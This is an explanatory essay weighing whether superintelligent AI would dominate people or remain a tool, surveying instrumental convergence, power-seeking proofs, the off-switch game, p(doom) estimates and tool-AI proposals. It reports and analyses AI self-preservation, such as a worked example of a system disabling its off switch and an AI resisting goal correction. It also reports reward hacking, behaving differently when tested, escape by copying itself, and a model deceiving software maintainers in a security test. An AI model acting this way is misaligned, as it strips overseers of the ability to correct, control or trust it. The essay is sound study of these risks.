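# Would AI that surpasses human intelligence threaten human rights and social order, or remain a tool?

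## What do the two sides disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that require intelligence when people do them, such as translating a text, driving a car or proving a theorem. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all areas of thought. It is still hypothetical, but researchers have debated for about seventy-five years what would happen if somebody built it. Some think it could escape human control and dominate people, who would then lose the rights and institutions they rely on. Others expect it to remain a tool, because designers will limit it to particular tasks or because people and institutions will keep control of it.

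Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at about the human level and superintelligence means AI beyond it, but many writers use the terms interchangeably, as the Norwegian Board of Technology observes in a joint report with the Norwegian Human Rights Institution. Definitions also differ on how far beyond the human level a superintelligence must be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) records two standards in use: AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, and AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) uses the second. A system could outthink any single physicist, lawyer or general and still be weaker than all of them working together through universities, courts and armies. The second definition therefore makes it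 easier to argue that humanity could not restrain a superintelligence, because it partly assumes that conclusion.

Definitions of AGI also differ. Amadori and colleagues use the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform, while Fourie uses it for human-level reasoning and adaptability in various contexts.

### Tools, agents and the scale between them

A tool does a bounded task when asked and pursues no aims beyond it. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions with little supervision. A translation program is a tool. It translates a paragraph of German into English and stops. An assistant acts as an agent if a shopkeeper gives it access to the firm's email, website and bank account and tells it to "grow this business". It has to decide for itself whether to cut prices, hire a salesman or write to the mayor, then act, look at the result and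 decide again, perhaps for months.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a system becomes an agent when an aim organises its actions. A thermostat, which reacts, and a script, which executes, are not agents. A language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) is not an agent on its own either; the agent is the whole loop of model, tools, memory and checks.

Most real systems fall somewhere between the translator and the shopkeeper's assistant. To place them, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade a system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is how much it does without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much it can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so that a robot in a factory outranks a program in a simulated game. Goal complexity runs from a single direct goal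 to goals that the system must break down, balance and interpret for itself. Generality is the breadth of tasks it can handle. They scored four systems, all of them now old:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (chat, with use of software tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
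| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The translation program would rank near the bottom because it automates one task, has one direct goal, and affects the world only through whoever reads the English. The business assistant would rank near the top for goal complexity, because the highest grade covers systems that can interpret underspecified objectives such as "grow this business". Its autonomy and efficacy would depend on what the shopkeeper lets it do. It is still close to a tool if it drafts invoices for approval, but not if it can send them and spend the proceeds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw the same contrast between an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that can execute them.

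AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, yet its row shows a score of 1 for efficacy and 1 for generality. A self-driving car, which nobody would call superintelligent, scores higher on all four dimensions. A system can therefore have great ability but little agency, and people who expect AI to remain a tool cite this. Their opponents can reply that the scores apply to a system as somebody has set it up, and change when a user gives the same underlying model a web browser, a memory or a bank account, so a customer may turn a tool into an agent within hours of buying it.

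Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims match what its developers or users intend. If a shopkeeper tells an AI assistant to grow the business and it does so by hiding a product's defects, it has followed the instruction but missed what the shopkeeper meant. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. Takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems also gain decisive power over human affairs. Alignment and control are separate safeguards, because a badly aligned system does limited harm while somebody can still switch it off, but once nobody can, safety depends on how well its developers aligned it.

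### From Turing to Bostrom

The worry that machines will take control is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to the English writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world and proposed destroying them all. The modern dispute begins with the mathematician Alan Turing, who argued in a talk for a BBC radio programme, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from 1951, in which Turing suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought that the species would still feel humbled.

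In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how machines might overtake people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

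Writers who quote the passage often leave out that proviso, as Gizmodo points out. They also tend to leave out the essay's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was enthusiastic about the machine, but he did not think an off switch would satisfy the proviso. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he imagined a machine that recommends its own operators and good pay for them, and selects older men who have no fear of losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. The early steps require no force, only that somebody accepts the machine's advice. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, just as they should with politicians.

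In 1966, a writer named Cade described a related problem for governments. A state that restricts the information its machine receives will get poor advice, but a state that lifts the restriction has in effect handed the machine control of the country. Cade expected some state to lift it anyway, since a nation with such an adviser would dominate nations without one. In his argument, competition between people is enough to put a machine in control, even if the machine never rebels.

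In *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known modern statement of the fear, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system would be very hard to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals. Part of his argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. On the other side, the engineer Eric Drexler pictures superhuman ability spread over many task-focused services, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology that people can keep under control, as they have with electricity.

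### Human rights and social order

A human right is a claim that every person has simply by being human, chiefly against those who hold power over them. Examples include the rights to life, a fair trial, privacy and free expression. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights listed such rights in 1948, and later treaties made most of them law for the states that ratify those treaties. Under human rights law, the state is the duty-bearer, meaning that it must respect and protect these rights. It must refrain from abuses such as torture and censorship, and it also has positive obligations, which are duties to protect people from others, for instance by investigating a killing or stopping a factory from poisoning a river.

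Companies have weaker obligations. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, they have a responsibility to respect rights by not causing harm and by dealing with the harm they are involved in. The Principles are not a treaty and create no new legal duties, although national law may impose some.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort agency by degree, while Fourie sorts it by kind: moral or legal, individual or collective, human or non-human. A corporation is widely accepted as a legal, collective, non-human agent that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but Fourie classes an individual AI system with legal agency as controversial. This matters when a system does something nobody told it to do, because a victim needs somebody who must answer for it. Fourie notes that in recent security incidents neither the companies nor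 their developers have taken responsibility. The Norwegian Board of Technology similarly argues that the protection of rights weakens when there is no responsible actor under legal obligations.

Social order is a broad term, but only some of what it covers matters for human rights. That includes accountable government, in which voters can remove officials and courts can overrule them, and the rule of law, under which public rules bind the powerful as well as everyone else. It also includes an economy in which people have bargaining power, which is easy to overlook because it appears in no bill of rights. A strike works only while the employer needs the workers, and a government that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has a reason to listen to them regardless of its constitution.

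### Four claims, often run together

Anyone who holds that superintelligence threatens human rights by taking over is making at least four claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It would have aims of its own.
3. People could not restrain it.
4. Human rights would suffer.

There are two main arguments that AI could surpass human intelligence. One is Good's point about machines that design machines. The other, a more general argument developed by the philosopher David Chalmers, is that the brain is a mechanical system, so engineers should be able to reproduce what it does, and they usually improve on a technology once they have it. Neither argument establishes when this would happen.

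Existing AI systems already outperform most people at some tasks, including Go and contest programming. Amadori and colleagues record that OpenAI's o3 model matched the 175th-best of 150,000 programming contestants and that a later OpenAI model came second in a world final. Those results date from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems have gone further and can also carry out long sequences of actions. In a British government security test that Fourie described in August 2026, Mythos 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to persuade one of them to approve malicious code. The limits of AI systems are harder to state because they keep changing. The second International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet bring about a loss of control, as Computer Weekly reported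 in *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), but it also called the technology's trajectory "deeply uncertain", and its conclusion is older than the test that Fourie describes. By the autumn of 2026 superintelligence was still hypothetical, and whether any system counted as AGI depended on the definition.

Saying that an AI has "aims of its own" does not necessarily mean that it is conscious. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have mental states like a person's. Among the definitions they collect, one from 1999 describes agents as systems that act autonomously to meet their design objectives, and another from 1997 describes an autonomous agent as acting in pursuit of "its own agenda". Much of the dispute is about whether an AI would pursue the objectives it was designed for or an agenda of its own. A system that reliably pursues something its designers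 did not intend has, for practical purposes, its own agenda, and a carelessly written objective may be enough to give it one. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question that cannot be settled by high intelligence alone.

The people who take superintelligence most seriously disagree about restraint. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first gains overwhelming power. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of it and dies out or is permanently disempowered. Adherents of these two doctrines largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economic and political order, so the question of restraint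 is less urgent for them.

A takeover requires the first three claims to all be true, so sceptics need to refute only one. In an invented example, someone who thinks superintelligence is 70 per cent likely, gives it a 70 per cent chance of having its own aims if it arrives, and a 70 per cent chance of resisting restraint if it has them, would put the chance of all three at about 34 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on nearly every step and still reach overall estimates that sound far apart.

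AI could harm human rights without taking over. In the dominance doctrine, the machine obeys perfectly, and the outcome is a single power that nobody can challenge. The Norwegian Board of Technology warns that a state with superintelligence may become too strong for democracy and civil rights to survive intact, and that if companies control the technology, rights may come to depend on contract terms. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, machines directed to serve, obey and protect people end up interfering in every part of life and lobotomising those who resist. A sceptic who shows that AI will have no aims of its own, or that people can always switch it off, has answered the fear of takeover, but the people who control it may still be a danger to everyone else.

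## Why might superintelligent AI come to dominate people?

The argument for expecting a takeover has five premises. Great ability brings power. A system can have great ability without humane goals. Most goals give a system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. Training does not reliably produce the goals designers intend. When two parties pursue incompatible goals, the more capable one usually wins.

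An AI would not need to be malicious to dominate people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the main worry is harm as a by-product, for instance because a system uses up resources that people need. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity's position to that of ants on land that an engineer is about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme, without any ill will towards them.

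### Ability and goals

People usually cite the human species as evidence that intelligence brings power. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival over the next century depends mostly on what people do. A superintelligence would also have an advantage that no human genius has had. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) points out that anyone with the code can copy software perfectly and run it on all the available hardware, whereas a person's cognitive powers stay in one brain. A law firm with a brilliant AI lawyer could run as many copies of it as its computers could handle.

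People may also hand power over to AI. Growiec and Prettner expect firms and governments to let AI systems make decisions because the systems are quicker and cheaper, and expect those that insist on human judgement to become less competitive than those that do not. Cade made much the same argument about states in 1966. AI would not have to seize power in this scenario, which is close to what other writers call gradual disempowerment. Sceptics reply that intelligence is not the same as power, since even a genius needs money and other people's cooperation.

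Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. If this is right, intelligence alone would not make a powerful machine kind. A system could plan brilliantly to end malaria or to count blades of grass, and its skill at planning would not determine which goal it pursued.

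Some philosophers expect sufficiently intelligent beings to discover what is right and then do it. Rendall and colleagues reply that such moral convergence is contested, and that a superintelligence could recognise moral truths without acting on them. Most con artists, for example, commit fraud knowing that it is wrong.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a machine needs general intelligence to escape human control, and in people this includes the ability to reflect on their goals and change them. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. A machine that could outwit everyone might therefore also be able to see that its goal was foolish. The usual reply is that a system has to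 judge its goals by some standard, and its current goals supply that standard. For example, a machine that aims to count blades of grass could reflect at length, keep that goal, and look for faster ways to count.

The thesis is also weaker than its defenders sometimes need it to be, because it is about which minds are possible and gives little indication of which ones companies will build. It would still be true if every superintelligence ever built were benevolent.

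### Reasons to stay switched on

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. The robot would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while switched off, and it would try to acquire more computing power to play better. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that has to prove a famous mathematical conjecture and converts the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment to do so.

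Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis in a 2012 paper. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals would help them achieve a wide range of final goals. These include preserving themselves, keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their thinking and technology, and acquiring more resources.

Suppose that a system assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to leaving it unfinished, and that there is a 20 per cent chance somebody will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, it has an 80 per cent chance of getting 10, which is worth 8 on average. If it disables the switch, it is sure to get 10, less 1 for the time and effort involved. Since 9 is more than 8, it disables the switch.

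| Chance of shutdown | Cost of disabling the switch | Value of leaving it alone | Value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 5% | 1 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 20% | 3 | 8 | 7 |

The system disables the switch only when the value of the task multiplied by the chance of shutdown is greater than the loss from disabling the switch. It would therefore leave the switch alone if the chance of shutdown fell to 5 per cent or that loss rose to 3.

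This calculation does not assume that the system fears death, and it applies to any task, from curing a disease to sorting invoices. But instrumental convergence is conditional, because a system has reason to interfere with people only if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Designers can make interference harder with locks and guards, or build a system that places a high value on obeying people. Greater ability can weaken these safeguards, since a more capable system can get past a lock more easily. It may also take on large projects that last for months, which give people more occasions to interrupt it and so give it more to gain from stopping them. Drexler objects that systems built for short, bounded tasks would have little to gain from interfering.

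In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks that Bostrom's formulation obscures the gap between the claim that power would be useful for many goals and the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Most of those who do pursue money or power stop far short of seeking permanent control over humanity, but the argument for takeover needs agents that would go that far. In terms of the sum, Thorstad is questioning the assumption that the machine values only the task.

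### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to use a proof to answer sceptics, who have long suspected that people who talk of power-hungry machines are projecting human instincts onto software. They used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function gives the reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

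Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, three of which are rooms and the fourth "off". There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states, and "off" gets the highest value in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown, because it can reach the state it values most only while it is running.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Under certain conditions, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the ways of reshuffling any reward function's values among the states. This result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure to at least three-quarters for one small example. They added that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man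 to die immediately.

The 2019 paper also defines power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward it gets for already being there. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. The agent has more power in states that give it more options. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

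Power in this sense is fairly harmless. For example, a doctor who keeps her phone charged has more of it than one who does not. Turner and colleagues conjecture by extrapolation that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they state that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others. Unlike real AI systems, their agents also maximise perfectly and see their whole environment. Turner and Tadepalli addressed part of this gap by extending the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions.

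Thorstad accepts the mathematics but raises three objections to its use. One is that the theorem concerns only shutdown, and avoiding shutdown does not imply disempowering humanity. A machine might avoid shutdown in order to save the whales, for example.

Another objection is that the result depends on how the modeller defines the states. Thorstad calls one alternative Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. If Dreamland replaces the single "off" state, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If that is a real prediction about AI, engineers have an easy remedy for dangerous machines. But the prediction may be absurd, because a sensible agent would treat the different ways of counting sheep as much the same, and in that case the number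 of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that what holds for "most" reward functions need not hold for any particular machine. He places a small positive value on helping an old lady across the road and a large negative value on robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most reshufflings of his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he narrowly escaped a life of crime, because his values came from his upbringing, just as an AI system's values come from its training.

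Turner now agrees with much of this. In a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he describes his own two papers as irrelevant counting arguments. His main example is a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. A vast number of functions fit those examples but get nearly every other sum wrong, yet training does not choose at random among the functions that fit. Turner limits his optimism to systems that developers do not deliberately train to pursue goals, and developers have since trained many systems to pursue goals.

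The theorem is therefore a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, because it shows how avoiding shutdown can follow from ordinary goal-seeking without any survival instinct. It gives very little information about how likely a real system is to avoid shutdown, which depends on what training produces.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

One proposal would give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only aim is to satisfy a person's wishes, but which does not know exactly what they are. The robot can go ahead with a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

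Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance it is worth minus 10. Going ahead is worth 6 minus 4, or 2, on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot waits, and the person knows what the plan is worth, the person will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 60 per cent of 10, or 6. The robot leaves its off switch working because it can learn that the plan is bad from the person's decision to use the switch.

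The result depends on the person being a good judge. If the person makes the wrong decision a tenth of the time, waiting is worth 5, still far better than going ahead. The advantage disappears when the error rate reaches 40 per cent. If the robot is instead 95 per cent confident that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.5, so an error rate of just 5 per cent removes the advantage. A robot that has studied people closely and thinks it understands them better than they understand themselves would have little reason to wait, and a superintelligent robot would presumably be more likely to think this.

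The robot also needs an accurate sense of how much it doesn't know. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a programming error in its assumptions about human wishes can remove its incentive to accept shutdown. The game also assumes a machine that already aims to satisfy human wishes, which is most of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. It shows what a safe design might look like, but not how to train a system to have it.

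### What training produces

Developers shape an AI system's goals through training rather than writing them line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program scores the system's behaviour, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Thorstad collects examples of systems that learned to score well without doing what their designers intended. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block, so it learned to stand the red block on end.

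A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its training is scored correctly. An agent in a simple game learned to open chests with keys, but because keys and chests were always present, it learned to pursue the keys themselves. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It is hard to spot in advance because an agent that pursues keys behaves the same as one that pursues open chests, as long as every key leads to a chest.

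In Russell's more frightening version, somebody asks a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to run clinical trials.

Thorstad thinks that examples like this belong to an earlier period, when designers had to reduce a goal to a formula. Language models have learned from an enormous range of human writing and understand what people mean. When he gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argues that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it, and he says no known case of misgeneralisation is nearly severe enough to lead to a takeover.

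Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o is good evidence that a language model can tell a monstrous plan from a reasonable one. It is weaker evidence of how such a model would act, since a question in a chat window offers no reward for cheating. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. They add that the most advanced systems can often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently when they do. This weakens the evidence from good behaviour in tests, including tests more elaborate than Thorstad's. Whether a system will be motivated to follow an instruction is now a bigger problem than whether it will understand it.

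### Could people stop it in time?

Turing suggested turning off the power at strategic moments. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work against a superintelligence, which could spread copies of itself across the internet or persuade somebody to leave it running. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's idea that it could send its source code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose and would like to dominate the world. They think people would have to act before the system became superintelligent. But if people and the AI both understood this, each would have a reason to strike first, even if each would rather cooperate.

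Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most uncompromising version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods anything like today's. They argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Engineers understand the training process but not the billions of numbers it produces, so they cannot read a system's goals from those numbers or correct the goals precisely.

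Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners that supply none. Similarly, once a superintelligence had the means to satisfy its preferences in new ways, it could pursue things just as far from what its trainers rewarded, and very few of the things it might prefer would involve keeping people alive and free. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how it would win, but they expect it to, just as someone playing chess against the best program can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves.

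They also argue that humanity would have to succeed on its first serious attempt. Engineers usually learn from failure, and aircraft are safe partly because investigators have studied so many crashes. But if a superintelligence took control, nobody would be able to study what went wrong. Engineers can practice on weaker systems, but they can't use them to test what happens when a system really could overpower everyone.

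Much depends on how different superintelligent AI would be from the systems before it. If ability grows gradually, developers will see many small failures and correct them, and each system should resemble the slightly less capable one before it. But if a system crosses the threshold suddenly, or behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so, past success is poor evidence that it will remain safe. The analogy between AI training and evolution is also open to challenge, because natural selection had no purpose and could not inspect its results, while developers can test a model every day and retrain it when they dislike what they find. Yudkowsky and Soares show how the worst outcome could happen under present methods, but their near-certainty that it will happen also requires every attempt at correction to fail.

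### From premises to a probability

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six steps that would all happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the previous ones had come true. An existential risk is a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or by leaving survivors permanently much worse off.

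| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% |
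| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5 per cent. Changing a single step can change the total considerably. For example, raising the probability that alignment is difficult from 40 to 80 per cent, while keeping Carlsmith's other figures, gives about 10 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his own overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

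Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, use four factors. They start with the arrival of transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people (p₁). Then AI takes over the main decisions (p₂), either by force or because people delegate them. Its goals may be misaligned from the beginning (p₃). If they are not, the system may still be impossible to correct when something later goes wrong (p₄). The probability of doom, by which they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment, is:

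p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The second half of the formula covers a danger that Carlsmith's steps do not list separately. An AI system could begin with excellent goals and manage a rapidly growing economy well, until the growth causes severe climate change and people ask it to change course. If the system resists changes to its original goals, it will refuse. Growiec and Prettner give some illustrative combinations and call their figures rough guesses.

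| Scenario | Arrives (p₁) | Takes over (p₂) | Misaligned (p₃) | Cannot be corrected (p₄) | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances Are Slim | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% |

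The three middle scenarios have similar values of p(doom) for different reasons. The agnostic scenario gives every step even odds. "Machines of Loving Grace" assumes that AI will certainly arrive but that people will probably keep control, while "Grok Will Know Better" assumes that people will probably lose control to a system that treats them well. A single figure for p(doom) doesn't show these differences, or how much of the risk comes from systems that start out aligned, which is slightly more than half in "Machines of Loving Grace".

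The formula treats every takeover by a misaligned system as doom. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what it means for AI to gain power and for people to lose it, and when the first would lead to the second. Thorstad reports that Bales distinguishes three senses of disempowerment and that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For example, a country loses relative power if its neighbour becomes a hundred times richer, but its citizens may be freer and more prosperous than before, whereas if the neighbour annexes the country, they lose their independence. Evidence that AI systems will hold most of the world's power therefore doesn't by itself show that people will be unable to run their own lives.

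People could lose the right to remove their rulers or appeal to a court and still live long, comfortable lives. Carlsmith's last step might then fail, because humanity's potential might survive, but people would still have lost accountable government.

### How the argument could fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and the authors describe four ways in which that could happen:

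- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

A technical plateau requires a barrier that neither money nor AI-assisted research can overcome. A ban has to bind every country capable of building superintelligent AI, including those that expect to gain from breaking it. Alignment has to succeed despite pressure from states and leaders, whom Rendall and colleagues expect to demand systems that serve their own interests over those of humanity.

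Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. If it had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 per cent. This problem is central to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's case. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), an analysis of interviews with AI experts, reports that he compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run for a hundred years or more without a single bug. That standard is too strict if people can recover from some failures, as they do from most software bugs, but Yampolskiy argues that an existential failure allows no second chance.

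The four stories' chances of failing are linked. A race between the United States and China could defeat a ban, leave developers less time for alignment, and make governments reluctant to disable their best systems. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6 per cent if they are independent, but 50 per cent in the extreme case where one cause decides all four. A common cause could also help them succeed together. A serious accident that people survived might persuade rival states to accept both a ban on the most dangerous research and strict oversight of everything else.

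## Could superhuman AI be built as task-specific services?

The argument that AI could take over is mostly about agents that pursue large goals over long periods. Some researchers reply that nobody needs to build such agents, because people could get superhuman medicine, engineering and translation from systems that answer a question or finish a short job and then stop. This would work only if systems could be superhuman without having aims of their own, and stayed that way once people relied on them.

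### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known early version of this proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, and was explaining why he would not recommend the institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. The institute wanted to find out how to give a superintelligent agent humane goals. Karnofsky thought the chance of catastrophe when such an agent was switched on would be above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

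He preferred something like Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes for distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, and the program has no goal that it could advance by tricking drivers into taking its route.

Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in a single instruction. Both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the main alternatives. Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the calculation, which he believed was possible for nearly all existing software. For example, Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply list its candidate answers with a score for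 each.

Karnofsky answered several objections. A tool might need more data, and collecting data is a kind of action, but the tool could recommend what to collect and let people approve each request until that kind of request had proved reliable. Engineers could use a tool to improve itself in a process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces another tool. Some people might build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. He replied that people that reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, so security measures were needed to stop them.

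Yudkowsky replied that showing somebody a plan sounds simple in English but is very hard to specify in mathematics. A program can't check every possible plan, so it needs clever ways to search. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. A planner that could beat people at problems like this would have to do original computer science and write its own code, so its internal workings would look much like an agent's.

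Displaying the reasons for a recommendation is also difficult. The chess program Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might be unable to confirm even that the protein would fold as predicted. They would have to take the advice on trust, which would remove much of the protection that Karnofsky expected from human judgement. A badly chosen measure of success could also make the advice harmful. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

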